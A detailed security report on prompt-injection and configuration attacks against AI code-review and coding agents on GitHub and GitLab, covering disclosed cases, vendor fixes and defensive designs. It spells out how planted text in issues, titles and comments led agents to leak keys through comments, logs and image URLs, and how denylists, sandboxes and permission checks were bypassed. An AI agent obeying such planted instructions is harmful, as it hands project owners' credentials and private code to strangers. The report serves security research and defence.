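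GitHub calls this key an app's most valuable secret and recommends storing it in a vault that can sign statements with the key but never reveals it. GitHub also permits storing it in an environment variable, but warns that an intruder who reads the variable can keep authenticating as the app. Wilcox (2026) observes that most developers gloss over the advice, partly because many tutorials show how to download the key and load it directly.

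A vault wouldn't have made the January attack harmless. If the review server had permission to request signatures, an intruder on that server could have requested them too. But the intruder would have needed continued access to the server, and the vault could have recorded each request. An attacker who had the key could leave the server and keep using the key until CodeRabbit replaced it.

A stricter design puts the key in a separate service that gives each review a token for one repository. Gill, Khanna and Loker (2025) described a system much like this in *Our security posture*, in September 2025. They say that CodeRabbit no longer passes fixed credentials to the programs that carry out reviews, and that a token service gives each process a short-lived token for its task. They don't say whether the service keeps the private key in a vault.

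### What an attacker could reach from inside the new sandbox

Under the September 2025 design, CodeRabbit creates a sandbox for each review, downloads the repository into it and runs the analysers there. The sandbox's only credential is a short-lived token for that repository. Tools in the sandbox can connect to the public internet when they need to, but not to CodeRabbit's internal network.

This would defeat the attack as Amiet carried it out. He used his own repository to reach everyone else's, but in the new sandbox he would get only a token for the repository he already owned.

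The remaining danger is to a project that receives a pull request from a stranger. If the stranger's files make an analyser run code, that code can reach:

- the downloaded repository, which is no secret if the project is public
- any other material that CodeRabbit has brought into the sandbox for the review
- the token
- the public internet, if the tool has access to it

The code could presumably also falsify the analysers' findings, which the model will read as part of its input.

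Gill and colleagues write that an intruder "would find nothing of value" in the sandbox, even after breaking its isolation. That overlooks the token. CodeRabbit's app can change a project's files, and the token may carry that permission. GitHub lets an app request a token with only some of the app's permissions, and read access is enough to download a repository. Gill and colleagues say that the token covers one repository but not whether it is read-only. If it can write, anyone who steals it would have the same power over that project as the attacker had at elementary-data, for as long as the token works.

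Customers can also increase what an attacker might reach. Since September 2026, CodeRabbit has had a setting that lets it use private repositories as context when reviewing public ones on several platforms, according to its release notes (CodeRabbit, 2026). The setting is off by default. A company that turns it on should consider that strangers can open pull requests on the public repository and read the resulting reviews.

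Amiet had recommended two layers of protection. The first was to isolate the analysers and give them no environment variables, on the assumption that attackers will run code through them. CodeRabbit's design does this. The second was to restrict outgoing traffic, either by allowing connections only to listed hosts or by cutting off the network for tools that don't need it.

CodeRabbit seems to have followed only part of that second recommendation. It blocks connections to its own network, but some tools can still reach the public internet, which an attacker would need to send a token elsewhere. *What the Vercel breach means for enterprise code security* (Khehra, 2026) described the same arrangement in April 2026. Neither account mentions a list of permitted hosts. Gill and colleagues mention automatic alerts for unexpected network activity, but a program can send a token out in a single request,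 before anyone responds to the alert.

A practical reason for leaving the network open is that some analysers need the project's dependencies, which the sandbox must download from package registries. An allowlist could cover those registries, but an attacker may still be able to upload data to a permitted host.

In the conference talk *LLMs Behind Bars*, Pai (2026), a principal engineer at CodeRabbit, takes a view closer to Amiet's. On one slide, Pai advises developers to "assume exfil is always possible", meaning that data can always get out. Pai suggests giving the sandbox a fake credential and sending its traffic through a proxy that substitutes the real one as each request leaves. An attacker who copied the fake credential couldn't use it elsewhere, but code in the sandbox could still make requests through the proxy during the review. Pai presents this as general advice, so it may not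 describe how CodeRabbit handles its own review tokens.

The slides also leave unclear how well customers are isolated from each other. CodeRabbit was starting about 500,000 sandboxes a day by June 2026, most of them presumably for reviews, and Pai describes the basic type as "multi-tenant". Agents that work more independently get a virtual machine for each customer. If "multi-tenant" has its usual meaning, several customers' sandboxes share a machine, and an attacker who escaped from one might reach the code and tokens in the others. Gill and colleagues promise separate containers for each review, but those containers could still share a machine, which would make their claim about a broken sandbox harder to accept.

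### Checking configuration files before running them

Amiet thought it was probably impossible to prevent code execution through the analysers, because vendors keep adding tools and the tools keep changing. CodeRabbit now runs more than 50 tools. It still tries to filter out dangerous settings, in addition to using the sandbox.

According to CodeRabbit's *RuboCop*, a RuboCop configuration file may load only the 15 names on CodeRabbit's allowlist. If the file lists anything else, CodeRabbit skips RuboCop. This blocks the method that Amiet used in January.

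That file can also contain Ruby code without naming an extension. RuboCop's *Configuration* explains that RuboCop processes the file as a template, including any Ruby code in it, before reading the settings. An allowlist of extensions doesn't cover this. CodeRabbit also skips files it can't parse safely and gives RuboCop a configuration that CodeRabbit has generated or wrapped itself. Those measures may well stop templates, but the documentation doesn't include that detail.

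ESLint is harder to filter. CodeRabbit scans its configuration for plugins and skips the tool if it finds one that isn't on an allowlist. Otherwise it uses the repository's configuration unchanged. That configuration can be a JavaScript file, which ESLint has to run to read the settings. Checking plugin names is easier than deciding whether an arbitrary program is harmless, so the sandbox has to contain whatever the scan misses. Google's Gemini CLI, a coding agent, also had a configuration-file flaw in 2026.

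Since September 16, 2026, customers have been able to write CodeRabbit's own settings in TypeScript, a programming language, so that the settings can vary with the pull request. The settings can also load parts from other repositories. If a pull request's version of the settings selects one of those repositories, CodeRabbit checks that both the pull request's author and the person who started the review have permission to read it.

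Two other changes limit what a pull request's author can do. In October 2026, CodeRabbit added a setting that stops authors from telling the bot to approve their own pull requests, though they can still do so by default. In November, it let customers choose which branch supplies the bot's main settings file, according to Releasebot's *CodeRabbit Release Notes* (2026), a collection of vendors' announcements. If a customer picks the default branch, edits to that file in a pull request don't affect its review. The option applies to CodeRabbit's settings file, so the separate files for RuboCop and ESLint may still come from the contributor.

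### Write access to workflows

No one seems to have disclosed another serious flaw in CodeRabbit as of late November 2026. But since January 2025, the app has gained a permission that would make a stolen key more dangerous.

The app now requests write access to `workflows`. CodeRabbit uses it for agents that repair failing CI jobs or write new workflows when a customer asks. The company says reviews never use it. According to CodeRabbit's *Upgrading permissions*, customers who installed the app earlier have to accept new permissions before the permissions take effect.

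In 2025, a thief with the private key would have needed to find a project whose existing workflow ran a script they could change. In a repository where the app can edit workflows, the thief could add a new one that sends the project's secrets to an outside server. The token service could reduce this risk by leaving the permission to edit workflows out of the tokens it issues for reviews, but that wouldn't help if someone stole the private key again. A new customer who wants only reviews must still grant this permission, because GitHub presents an app's requested permissions as a single package.

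## How planted text made review agents reveal keys and code

Most of Amiet's attacks on Qodo and CodeRabbit exploited ordinary code that processed a comment or a settings file, and did not involve the model. In 2025 and 2026, other researchers manipulated the model by planting instructions in text that an AI tool would read. The tool then used its own access to fetch something valuable and displayed or published it. The researchers demonstrated this on tools from GitLab, Google, Anthropic and GitHub and, as far as their reports show, took nothing from other people's projects.

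### Private code in the address of an image

GitLab Duo is an assistant built into GitLab that answers questions about code, issues and merge requests. It ran on Anthropic's Claude when the security company Legit Security examined it. According to Legit Security's *Remote Prompt Injection in GitLab Duo Leads to Source Code Theft*, published in May 2025, Duo drew on everything on the page when it answered a question. The researchers hid instructions in descriptions, comments, commit messages and source files, and Duo followed them in all four.

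People looking at the same page would have seen nothing odd. The researchers wrote some instructions in invisible Unicode characters, encoded others, and used GitLab's formula feature to display white text on the white page.

With these instructions, the researchers could make Duo recommend a malicious JavaScript package, present a link to a fake login page as trustworthy, or tell a reviewer that a harmful merge request was safe. These attacks all depended on a person acting on the bad advice. To extract data without anyone's help, the researchers needed a second flaw, which they found in how the chat window displayed answers.

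Duo wrote its answers in Markdown, a simple formatting language, and the page converted each line to HTML as it arrived. Because the page did not yet have the full structure of the answer, HTML that should have appeared as plain text could become active. GitLab passed the answers through DOMPurify, a widely used filter that blocks most script attacks, but by default this filter keeps images, forms and links. An image alone can leak data, because the browser automatically requests it from the address in the answer, and that address can include the data.

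Duo also had the same access as the person using it, and it could look up a merge request that the person didn't have open. The attack went like this:

1. The attacker hides instructions in a source file in a merge request on a public project.
2. Someone who can also see a private project asks Duo an ordinary question about the file.
3. Duo follows the instructions, fetches the changes from a merge request in the private project, encodes them and adds them to the address of an image on the attacker's server.
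4. The person's browser tries to load the image, which delivers the private code to the attacker.

Legit Security carried this out against a private iOS project. It argues that the same method would have leaked confidential issues, including reports of unfixed vulnerabilities. The attacker had to tell Duo which private merge request to fetch, but GitLab's URLs follow a regular pattern, so someone who knew a private project's name could probably have guessed the URL.

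The leak through an image used a technique that was already well known. Willison, a software developer who commented on the report under the same title, called it "yet another example of the classic Markdown image exfiltration attack".

Legit Security reported the flaws on February 12, 2025. GitLab changed the chat window to stop displaying images, forms and similar elements that point outside gitlab.com. This closes the automatic channel even if planted text has misled the model. Legit Security writes that GitLab also fixed the prompt injection, but the only patch it describes is the display change, which doesn't stop planted text from changing what Duo tells a reviewer. *Security threats in agentic systems*, part of GitLab's current documentation, still lists merge request descriptions, code comments and file contents among the ways malicious instructions can reach its agents.

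### Keys in the text of an issue

The Duo attack needed a user to ask a question, but a workflow can start an agent as soon as a stranger writes something. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all ship ready-made integrations for GitHub's CI service, according to *GitInject* (2026). In December 2025, Daelman's *PromptPwnd* described a weakness that the security company Aikido had found in several such workflows. These workflows pasted text from issues, pull requests or commits into the prompt of an agent that held valuable credentials and had tools that could publish text or run commands.

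Aikido's confirmed example was a workflow that sorted new issues in Google's repository for its coding agent, Gemini CLI. The workflow passed each issue's title and body as environment variables, the precaution that would have protected elementary-data, but the model still received that text in its prompt.

The agent could use only four commands, to print text and to view, edit and comment on issues. Daelman disguised a paragraph in an issue as additional project guidance. It instructed the agent to rewrite the issue to include its Gemini API key and GITHUB_TOKEN, and the agent did. Daelman writes that a Google Cloud access token in the same job could have leaked the same way. Limiting the commands didn't prevent the leak because one of them published text and the agent's environment held the keys.

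Aikido ran this test on a private copy of the repository with test credentials, and Google fixed the workflow within four days of the report. The test shows that a stranger could have taken the keys, but there is no sign that anyone did. Aikido's claim that the weakness affects at least five Fortune 500 companies is harder to assess, because Aikido doesn't name them and Daelman says that only some workflows are confirmed to be exploitable, some of them only with a collaborator's permissions. Aikido also sells a scanner for the problem, though it released its detection rules for anyone to use.

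One or two settings often determine whether an outsider can start the agent. Anthropic's Claude Code Action runs by default only for people with write access. Daelman found that a privileged token almost always leaks when a maintainer turns that check off. OpenAI's Codex action has a similar check, but a maintainer would also have to relax a second setting to make it vulnerable.

Two academic teams have since searched for such workflows on a larger scale. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*, examined 13,392 workflows that use AI-assisted actions. Their scanner flagged 519, and they confirmed that an outsider or a contributor with few privileges could exploit 496 of these. They reported 187 of the previously unknown cases to maintainers, who had accepted or fixed 24 when the paper was written. Only 21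 of the 1,033 actions they surveyed had an explicit control over who could start them, although 301 of the 1,033 did not use a language model.

Wang and colleagues also distinguish two routes that need different defences. Planted text can make the agent misuse a tool, as in Daelman's test, or it can shape the agent's answer, which a later script uses without checking. Taking tools away from the agent does not block the second route. OpenAI's Codex repository had a workflow of this second kind, in which a script applied the agent's list of labels to an issue. The worst that script could do was apply a wrong label, but a script that used the answer to choose a file or a release would be more dangerous.

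The other team, at Johns Hopkins University, built a program that works out how to start a workflow's agent, finds out which tools the agent can use, and rewrites its planted text until the attack succeeds (Fendley, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *Comment and Control*). They ran the workflows in private copies with made-up secrets. They report that the program could hijack 4,174 of 112,568 workflows. That is many more than Wang and colleagues found, but the Johns Hopkins sample covered all kinds of workflow in active repositories, so the two rates aren't comparable.

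### A review that contained its own keys

The Johns Hopkins paper shares its name with an earlier disclosure. In *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft*, published on April 15, 2026, Wyze Labs engineer Guan described attacks on three AI agents that run on GitHub. Guan found the first attack alone and worked on the others with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins. The name "Comment and Control" is a pun on "command and control", the term for the servers that attackers use to direct malware. These attacks needed no such server because the attacker could send instructions and receive the stolen keys through GitHub.

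The first target was Claude Code Security Review, an action that has Claude check pull requests for vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Automate security reviews with Claude Code* introduced it as a way to analyse every new pull request automatically. (It is a separate product from Claude Code Action, though some news coverage mixed up the two.) Guan's attack took four steps:

1. Guan opened a pull request with a title that appeared to end the material under review and then continued with new instructions. The action inserted the title into its prompt unchanged.
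2. The instructions told Claude to list the programs running on the runner, along with their environment variables. Claude could do this because the action had started it without restricting its tools.
3. The list included the project's Anthropic API key and the job's GITHUB_TOKEN, since Claude had inherited all of the job's environment variables.
4. Claude reported the list as a security finding, and the action posted it as a comment under the pull request.

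Guan did this in a demonstration repository. The same output appeared in the job's log. An attacker could have collected the keys from the log without leaving anything visible in the pull request's conversation, and few people read the logs of a routine job.

A thief could have used the API key at the project's expense until someone revoked it. The token was less useful to a thief if the project had kept the permissions in Anthropic's sample workflow, which let the job comment on pull requests and read the project's files but not change them. Any other secret in the job's environment would also have leaked.

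### Which projects a stranger could attack

Anthropic rated the flaw critical, first at 9.3 out of 10 on the CVSS scale and then at 9.4. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties*, the company raised the score after asking whether the method could also steal data such as GitHub tokens and being told that it could.

This rating describes what an attacker gains in a project with a vulnerable setup, not how many projects have one. Anthropic's sample workflow runs on `pull_request`, so it gets no secrets for pull requests from forks. A public project that copied the sample unchanged was therefore protected from strangers, but it also got no reviews of the code they submitted.

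The most clearly exposed projects had switched to `pull_request_target` so that the action could review outside contributions. According to Wiz's *The (In)security Landscape of AI-Powered GitHub Actions (Part 2/2)*, the action was one of several that didn't check who had started them and left this to the maintainers. Guan says only that repositories using `pull_request_target` this way exist. According to VentureBeat's *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection*, most AI agent integrations need `pull_request_target` to get their secrets, but the article gives no figures.

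VentureBeat also counts collaborators as a risk. They can open pull requests from branches in the project's own repository, and the jobs these trigger do get secrets. But anyone who can push a branch can already edit its workflow file to print the secrets, so the flaw adds little to what a malicious collaborator can do. It could matter more when a trusted person or bot copies an outsider's words into a pull request title, for example when turning an issue into a pull request.

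Agents that respond to comments and issues leave a wider opening, because those jobs get secrets whoever wrote the text.

Some evidence suggests that real projects had exposed the security reviewer. Fendley and colleagues list a workflow in the open-source project liam-hq/liam from which their program could extract credentials through a pull request. The workflow used Anthropic's action, and its only defence was in the prompt. The team tested a copy with made-up secrets, so the test alone doesn't show what the live workflow would have revealed, but they received a bounty for the report.

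Real attackers seem to have paid little attention to review bots so far. Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, searched 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments, mostly from August 2025 to September 2026, for hidden text addressed to AI agents. They found 43 attacks. Nineteen tried to steal secrets, but only four were in pull requests and only two targeted a review agent. The search left out visible titles, so it would have missed an attack like Guan's on the security reviewer.

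### One blocked command

Guan reported the flaw to Anthropic in October 2025 and received $100 in November. Anthropic told him that the action "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". The company then blocked `ps`, the command he had used to list running programs, and updated its documentation.

The fix is a denylist with one entry, and other commands can read the same information on a Linux machine. Qodo's list of forbidden settings had the same weakness, and Amiet got around it twice. In SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*, Guan says the attack still works in principle with different wording, but he didn't attempt a full bypass after the fix. The action still had broad access to tools.

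Anthropic's main answer is to have maintainers keep untrusted pull requests away from the action. In July 2026, the action's README, *Claude Code Security Reviewer*, still said that the action was not hardened against prompt injection and should be used only on trusted pull requests. It also recommended a GitHub setting that requires a maintainer's approval before workflows run for any outside contributor. According to VentureBeat, the action is meant for a project's own contributions, and users who open it to outsiders accept the extra risk.

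This position is consistent, and the sample workflow fits it, but it rules out the contributions that a project has most reason to check for security. The advice about approval also doesn't protect the most exposed projects, because GitHub's approval step applies to `pull_request` jobs, and `pull_request_target` jobs start without it.

Where approval does apply, its protection depends on what the maintainer sees. Most maintainers would notice a title full of instructions, but they could easily miss text hidden in a description. Fendley and colleagues describe how an attacker can also submit harmless text, wait for a maintainer to approve it, and then edit it before the agent fetches it.

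### The Gemini and Copilot versions

Google's Gemini CLI Action put an issue's title, body and comments into the prompt, with warnings about untrusted content. To attack it, the researchers opened an issue and added comments that included a fake section of trusted content. Gemini treated this section as genuine and posted its own API key in a public comment. Google paid $1,337.

Warnings had already failed once, but SecurityWeek reports, citing Guan, that Google responded by adding more warnings to the system prompt and did not change the agent's tools.

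Models refuse some requests of this kind, but not reliably. Wiz found that the default models in these actions were very careful with secrets that a workflow passes in the usual way but could miss credentials that another step had saved to a file on the runner. In one test, an issue asked Gemini for an inventory of the project's files. Gemini refused to publish the inventory as a new issue, but it printed the contents, including a Google Cloud key, in the workflow's log.

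GitHub's Copilot agent writes code instead of reviewing it. When a user assigns it an issue, it opens a pull request with a solution. Guan put instructions in an HTML comment in an issue, so anyone viewing the page would see only a harmless request. Unlike the other two attacks, this one needed a victim to assign the issue to Copilot.

GitHub had given Copilot three runtime defences in addition to any protection from the model and prompt. One removes credentials from the environment of the commands that Copilot starts, another scans its changes for secrets before Copilot uploads them, and the third is a firewall that restricts its network connections. None of them stopped Copilot from including four credentials in a public pull request.

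GitHub first closed the report, saying this was a known issue and it couldn't reproduce the attack. Guan replied with parts of Copilot's code showing that GitHub had meant to prevent this attack. GitHub reopened the report and paid $500 in March 2026. It described the flaw as an "architectural limitation" and said it was exploring further restrictions.

Removing hidden text before the agent reads it would have stopped this version of the Copilot attack. Nakibly and Babo tried this when they replayed their 43 real attacks against five models. One small, fast model carried out 19% of the attacks, but none succeeded after the researchers removed the HTML comments. Removing them is easy and barely affects the agent's work. It wouldn't have stopped the attack on Claude Code Security Review, which used a visible title.

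### What an allowlist has to cover

Guan argues that vendors should list the few tools, secrets and network connections an agent may use, instead of blocking individual commands. He compares the agent to a new employee, who gets only the access the job requires. A reviewer that never needs to run commands, for example, shouldn't be able to run them.

That would have prevented the attack on Anthropic's action as Guan carried it out. But the Gemini cases show that an allowlist can still permit too much. In Aikido's test, four permitted commands were enough for the attack to work. Fendley and colleagues later attacked a version of Google's action that let the agent use only approved commands, such as those for reading and searching files. They disguised their planted text as a bug report with a request for diagnostic information. The agent used a permitted command to read the credentials from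 the memory of the program that had started it, where Google's filter didn't apply. Google acknowledged and fixed the flaw.

The same team measured how much each layer of defence slowed their program, using nine combinations of action and model. The models were from 2025 and included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On average, the program needed between 1 and 2.3 attempts to get a model to make a harmful request, and between 2.3 and 6 to complete the theft. Two general-purpose programs for misleading models did much worse where the action limited its tools in code. So the limits in code helped more than the warnings in the prompt, but an attacker who studied those limits could find gaps in them.

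Maintainers therefore have to judge an allowlist by what each permitted tool can reach. A file-reading tool is safe in a folder that contains only the pull request, but an attacker can use it to steal keys if it can read the rest of the runner. Maintainers also can't remove the agent's ability to publish, because it has to post its review. Fendley and colleagues recommend controlling who can start the agent, as well as its credentials, tools and outputs. The model provider's key is hard to withhold because the program has to use it. Pai's proxy gives the agent only a fake credential, which would at least keep it from publishing a key that works elsewhere.

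### The missing CVEs and advisories

Anthropic, Google and GitHub paid Guan and his colleagues a total of $1,937. According to VentureBeat, none of the three companies had published a security advisory or obtained a CVE for the flaws by April 18, 2026. VentureBeat also reported that all three had quietly patched their products, though GitHub's reply to Guan promised only to look for further restrictions.

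Vulnerability scanners search for known CVEs, so they had nothing to report. The Next Web points out that this matters most to people who have pinned an action to an old version. The sample workflow for Claude Code Security Review follows the main branch, so projects that copied it received Anthropic's fix automatically. Projects that had followed the usual security advice and pinned a version kept the flaw without being told about it.

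The vendors' defenders could say that prompt injection doesn't fit the CVE system. A CVE normally covers a fault that a new version corrects, but no version of a language model reliably ignores planted instructions. The Next Web grants that these flaws fall into a grey area but argues that a stolen token does the same damage however the thief got it. The Register's opinion piece *AI vendors' response to security flaws* (2026) is harsher, accusing AI companies of describing flaws in their products as expected behaviour and leaving customers to deal with them.

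The critics have the stronger argument about Anthropic's action. There may be no complete way to stop Claude from following planted instructions, but the action's developers chose to give it every tool and every environment variable. Those were ordinary decisions in specific versions of the code, and Anthropic partly reversed one of them in a commit that an advisory could have named.

Precedent also supports the critics. Wiz cites several earlier CVEs for Claude Code that describe attacks in which untrusted text must first reach the model, although VentureBeat wrote in April that nobody had yet issued a CVE for prompt injection in a coding agent. By August 2026, Anthropic had assigned another CVE, CVE-2026-54316, to a later Claude Code flaw involving prompt injection, according to eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026*.

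A CVE would have been less useful for Copilot, because GitHub runs that agent and users have no old version to replace, but an advisory could still have helped them. Guan suggests that users check any issues they have assigned to Copilot for hidden comments, since the credentials may already be in a pull request that anyone can read.

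## Who could start Claude Code Action and what it could read

Guan's first target, Claude Code Security Review, let maintainers decide who could start it. Claude Code Action, Anthropic's general-purpose action, reviews pull requests, sorts issues, answers questions and writes code. It has a built-in check that, by default, lets it run only for people with write access to the repository. Those people can already change the project's files, so they gain little by misleading Claude.

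The check covers the person who starts a run, but Claude may still read text that other people wrote. Several findings from 2026 show how hard it was to keep those people from influencing the run.

### Two modes and a shared app

The action has two modes, according to Anthropic's *Claude Code GitHub Actions*. In interactive mode, Claude waits until someone mentions it in a comment, a review or a new issue. In automation mode, the workflow file contains a prompt, and Claude starts as soon as the chosen event occurs. Automatic reviews and issue sorting use automation mode.

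Claude normally posts comments and changes files through the Claude GitHub App, which maintainers install alongside the action. Several Anthropic products share this app, so it has more permissions than the action needs. The action uses write access to `contents`, `issues` and `pull-requests`. According to *Security*, the action's security page, the app also had write access to `discussions` and `workflows` as of June 2026, for features Anthropic had not yet released. Maintainers who want to grant fewer permissions have to create their own app.

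Each run has to get the app's token from Anthropic. It first uses the OpenID Connect (OIDC) standard to request a signed statement from GitHub identifying its workflow and repository. Anthropic's server checks the statement and returns a short-lived token for that repository. This keeps the app's private key off the runner, which is safer than CodeRabbit's arrangement in early 2025. But the runner still holds the credentials for requesting the statement, and anyone who copies them can use them to get a token the same way.

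### Any GitHub App could pass the check

*Poisoning Claude Code* (2026), by RyotaK of the security company GMO Flatt Security, described a flaw in the action's check for write access. The action accepted any account whose name ended in "[bot]", the suffix GitHub gives to apps, without checking the app's permissions.

Anyone can register a GitHub App, and an app can open issues on a public repository without being installed there, just as an ordinary user can. The exception would have been reasonable if only administrators could bring an app into a repository. Interactive mode also checked that the account belonged to a human, but automation mode didn't.

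RyotaK used the workflow that sorted issues in Anthropic's `claude-code` repository as his example. The attack went like this:

1. The attacker registers an app, installs it on a repository of their own and uses its token to open an issue on the target project.
2. The issue starts the workflow, and the action lets the run continue because an app opened the issue.
3. Claude fetches the issue, whose text looks like an error message from the fetching tool. Claude tries to recover from the supposed error by running commands that the text contains.
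4. The commands read the environment variables, and Claude copies them into the issue, where the attacker can see them.
5. The attacker uses the OIDC credentials among those variables to request a signed statement, then exchanges it with Anthropic's server for the app's token.

The workflow's tool allowlist let Claude list labels and read, search and update issues. It failed in two ways. Claude Code ran some simple file-reading commands without asking for approval, even though they weren't on the list. The attacker could also use the issue-updating tool, which was on the list, to get the data out, as in Aikido's test of Gemini CLI.

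Claude Code also blocked the obvious ways to read the environment variables, but RyotaK got around this. He notes that a simple version of the fake error message didn't work reliably and that the real attack needed more careful wording.

The stolen token could change the project's code, issues, pull requests and workflow files. That made it more powerful than the tokens Amiet took from PR-Agent, which couldn't edit workflow files. The action did not yet need permission to edit those files.

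### Anthropic's own copy of the action

Anthropic used a similar workflow in Claude Code Action's own repository. An attacker could therefore have used the action to get write access to that repository and add malicious code, which other projects would then have run in their workflows.

The malicious code would have reached projects that follow a moving label, such as the `v1` in Anthropic's sample workflow, if the attacker could also point the label at the altered code. A project that had pinned the action to a specific commit would have been safe until its maintainers updated the pin, so RyotaK's claim that every repository using the action would have been compromised is too broad. The code would have started with access to whatever each workflow gave the action, which normally includes a key to Anthropic's models and often the means to get an app token.

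RyotaK tested the attack only in his own repositories. The Hacker News (2026), a security news site, found no public sign that anyone had used it against a live project.

### A security fix described as a bug fix

RyotaK reported the bypass on January 12, 2026. Three days later, Anthropic merged ashwin-ant's *fix: add checkHumanActor to agent mode* (2026), which extended the human-actor check to automation mode. The change first shipped in version 1.0.30. RyotaK dates the fix to January 16 and says version 1.0.94 contains the fixes for everything he reported, including later bypasses.

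According to the description of the January change, the check would stop Claude from rapidly restarting itself in a loop, which had got users banned. The description doesn't mention an attack, so a maintainer who read it would have had little reason to hurry, and RyotaK didn't publish until June 1.

The change broke at least one project's reviews. Developers who test Linux kernel patches had been starting the action from a bot, and they discovered that this had worked only because the check was missing. They fixed it by naming the bots to allow, which is now the normal way to let a bot start the action.

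Anthropic scored RyotaK's findings at 7.8 on version 4.0 of the CVSS scale. It paid him $3,800, plus $1,000 for the bypasses.

### An example workflow open to everyone

RyotaK found a second way to start the action that didn't require an app. The `allowed_non_write_users` option lets named users without write access start it, or everyone if the maintainer enters an asterisk. Anthropic described the option as risky in its documentation, but its own example workflow for sorting issues allowed everyone, because most people who report bugs to a public project can't write to its repository. Many projects copied the example.

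The example gave Claude a token that could write only to `issues`. Claude also posted a summary of its work on the run's public page, and a stranger could trick it into including the token in that summary. The stranger could then use the token to edit issues written by people the action trusted.

This made it possible to attack the project's main Claude workflow. An attacker could wait for a maintainer to open an issue that mentioned Claude, then change the text after the workflow had started but before Claude fetched it. The action had approved the run because a maintainer opened the issue, so it would treat the attacker's text as the maintainer's. The attacker could then get the app's token in the same way as before.

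Anthropic made several changes after RyotaK's reports:

- It turned off the public summary by default.
- It made the action ignore issues and comments that someone edits after the trigger.
- It began removing credentials from the environment of programs that Claude Code starts.
- In its own workflows, it put a filter in front of GitHub's command-line program, which could leak data through a command for viewing issues. The command accepts a web address in place of an issue number, and a misled Claude could put a secret in that address.

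It also tried to catch the risky option earlier. On February 24, *Add non-write users check workflow* (OctavianGuzu, 2026) added a check to Anthropic's repository that requests a security review whenever a pull request adds or changes the option. A week before, attackers had exploited a similar configuration at Cline, a coding tool.

### Settings from the contributor's branch

A maintainer can also start a run that reads an outside contributor's files. Tenable's *Anthropic Claude Code Action Runner Arbitrary Code Execution via Malicious MCP Server* (2026) describes how the action downloaded the contributor's branch and loaded project settings from it. One settings file could name a program to start as a server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to extra tools. If a maintainer asked Claude to look at the pull request, the action started the contributor's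 program without anyone's approval, and the program could read all the workflow's secrets.

Amiet had already found the same flaw in CodeRabbit's use of RuboCop. The attacker didn't have to mislead Claude. The check on write access worked as designed, because the maintainer who made the request had write access.

HackerOne, the service that handles Anthropic's vulnerability reports, first classified the finding as a configuration issue. Anthropic reopened it, rated its severity low, then medium, and fixed it in version 1.0.78 in March 2026. According to *Security*, the action now restores the project's Claude settings from the base branch, though the page doesn't connect this change to Tenable's report.

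### A sandbox for commands but not for reading files

Removing credentials from the programs that Claude Code starts helps only if Claude has no other way to read them. Microsoft began its research after seeing injection attempts in public repositories, and it found that Claude could still read the credentials another way.

Claude Code can run a shell command, or it can use a built-in tool called Read to open a file. For shell commands, Anthropic had built a sandbox with Bubblewrap, a Linux program that isolates other programs, and removed the credentials from the sandbox's environment variables. The Read tool was part of Claude Code's main process, which needs the API key to contact the model. The two routes looked like this:

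```
Shell command:  Claude Code's main process (has the API key)
                  -> separate process in the sandbox (key removed)
                       -> opens the file

Read tool:      Claude Code's main process (has the API key)
                  -> opens the file
```

Most files have the same contents whether a shell command or the Read tool opens them. But Linux has a special file that lists the environment variables of the process that opens it. Opening it with a shell command in the sandbox returned a list without the key, while opening it with the Read tool returned the main process's list, which included the key.

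Microsoft tested this in its own lab, with a workflow that people without write access could start. Anthropic's protections turn on automatically in such a workflow, so the leak happened despite them. The planted text presented the task as a compliance review and asked Claude to leave off the beginning of the key. Claude was less likely to refuse to print the shortened key, and GitHub's filter for secrets didn't recognise it. The missing part is the same for every key of this type, so an attacker can put it back.

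The researchers first gave an AI model access to the runner, but an hour of automated testing found nothing. They then gave it the code for the action and its underlying software, and found the gap while directing the model and checking its results. An attacker could do the same with that code.

Microsoft reported the problem on April 29, 2026, and Anthropic fixed it on May 5 in Claude Code 2.1.128. The Read tool can no longer open several sensitive files in `/proc`, the folder where Linux provides information about running programs. This is another denylist, but it is better than the single blocked command in the security reviewer because it blocks the files themselves, however the request is worded. Microsoft doesn't say that Anthropic moved the tool into the sandbox. If the tool is still outside the sandbox, it may be able to read credentials that another step has saved elsewhere on the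 runner, like the file that exposed a Google Cloud key in Wiz's test of Gemini.

Version 2.1.128 refers to Claude Code, not the action, which includes Claude Code and updates it from one release to the next. A project that pinned the action at 1.0.94 on RyotaK's advice should check which version of Claude Code that release includes.

Microsoft also recommends that no workflow combine untrusted input, access to secrets, and the ability to change things or communicate with the outside. This is sound advice, but a bot that reviews strangers' pull requests needs all three in some form, since it reads their text, uses a model key and posts a review. Maintainers can still make the secrets less useful to an attacker. Microsoft suggests a separate key for each workflow, with alerts when someone uses it from a new address.

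### Permission from one event and comments from another

Claude Code Action records when a run was triggered and withholds from Claude any comments posted or edited later. A commit message in the project's repository explains this rule as a defence against people who change comments after the trigger. In August 2026, CodeAnt, which sells its own AI code reviewer, described a flaw in the rule.

This works only if the action has the right time. In *How a Triage User Injects Into a Claude Code Action Write Run*, Jha found that version 1.0.185 could get the time wrong when a maintainer started Claude by adding a label to an issue. The action checked the permissions of the person who had added the label, but it took the time from the most recent event in the issue's history in which anyone had added a label with that name. It didn't check that this event was the one that had started Claude, or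 that the same person had added the label.

The attacker in this case is a collaborator with GitHub's triage role, who can comment and manage labels but can't change code. Jha's test used this timeline:

- At 10:01, a maintainer adds the label, and the run starts with permission to write to the repository.
- At 10:02, the collaborator posts a comment. It is too late to count.
- At 10:03, the collaborator removes the label and adds it again.

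When the action then looked up the time, it got 10:03 and included the comment. The action would have rejected the collaborator if they had tried to start this run, but they could still change what it read after the maintainer approved it.

Jha tested the effect with a harmless task. The maintainer's issue told Claude to copy a release approval value from the comments into a file and push the result. The collaborator's comment supplied a false value and contained no instructions. In each run with the second label event, the action wrote the false value and pushed the file to a local repository. When Jha left out that event or used a different label, the action excluded the comment and no file appeared.

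The test used made-up credentials, and a local stand-in apparently replaced the Claude model. The test therefore shows that the comment reached the prompt and that the action's tools could write the result to a repository, but it is weaker evidence of how a real model would have behaved. That limitation matters little for this task because the maintainer had asked for the value to be copied.

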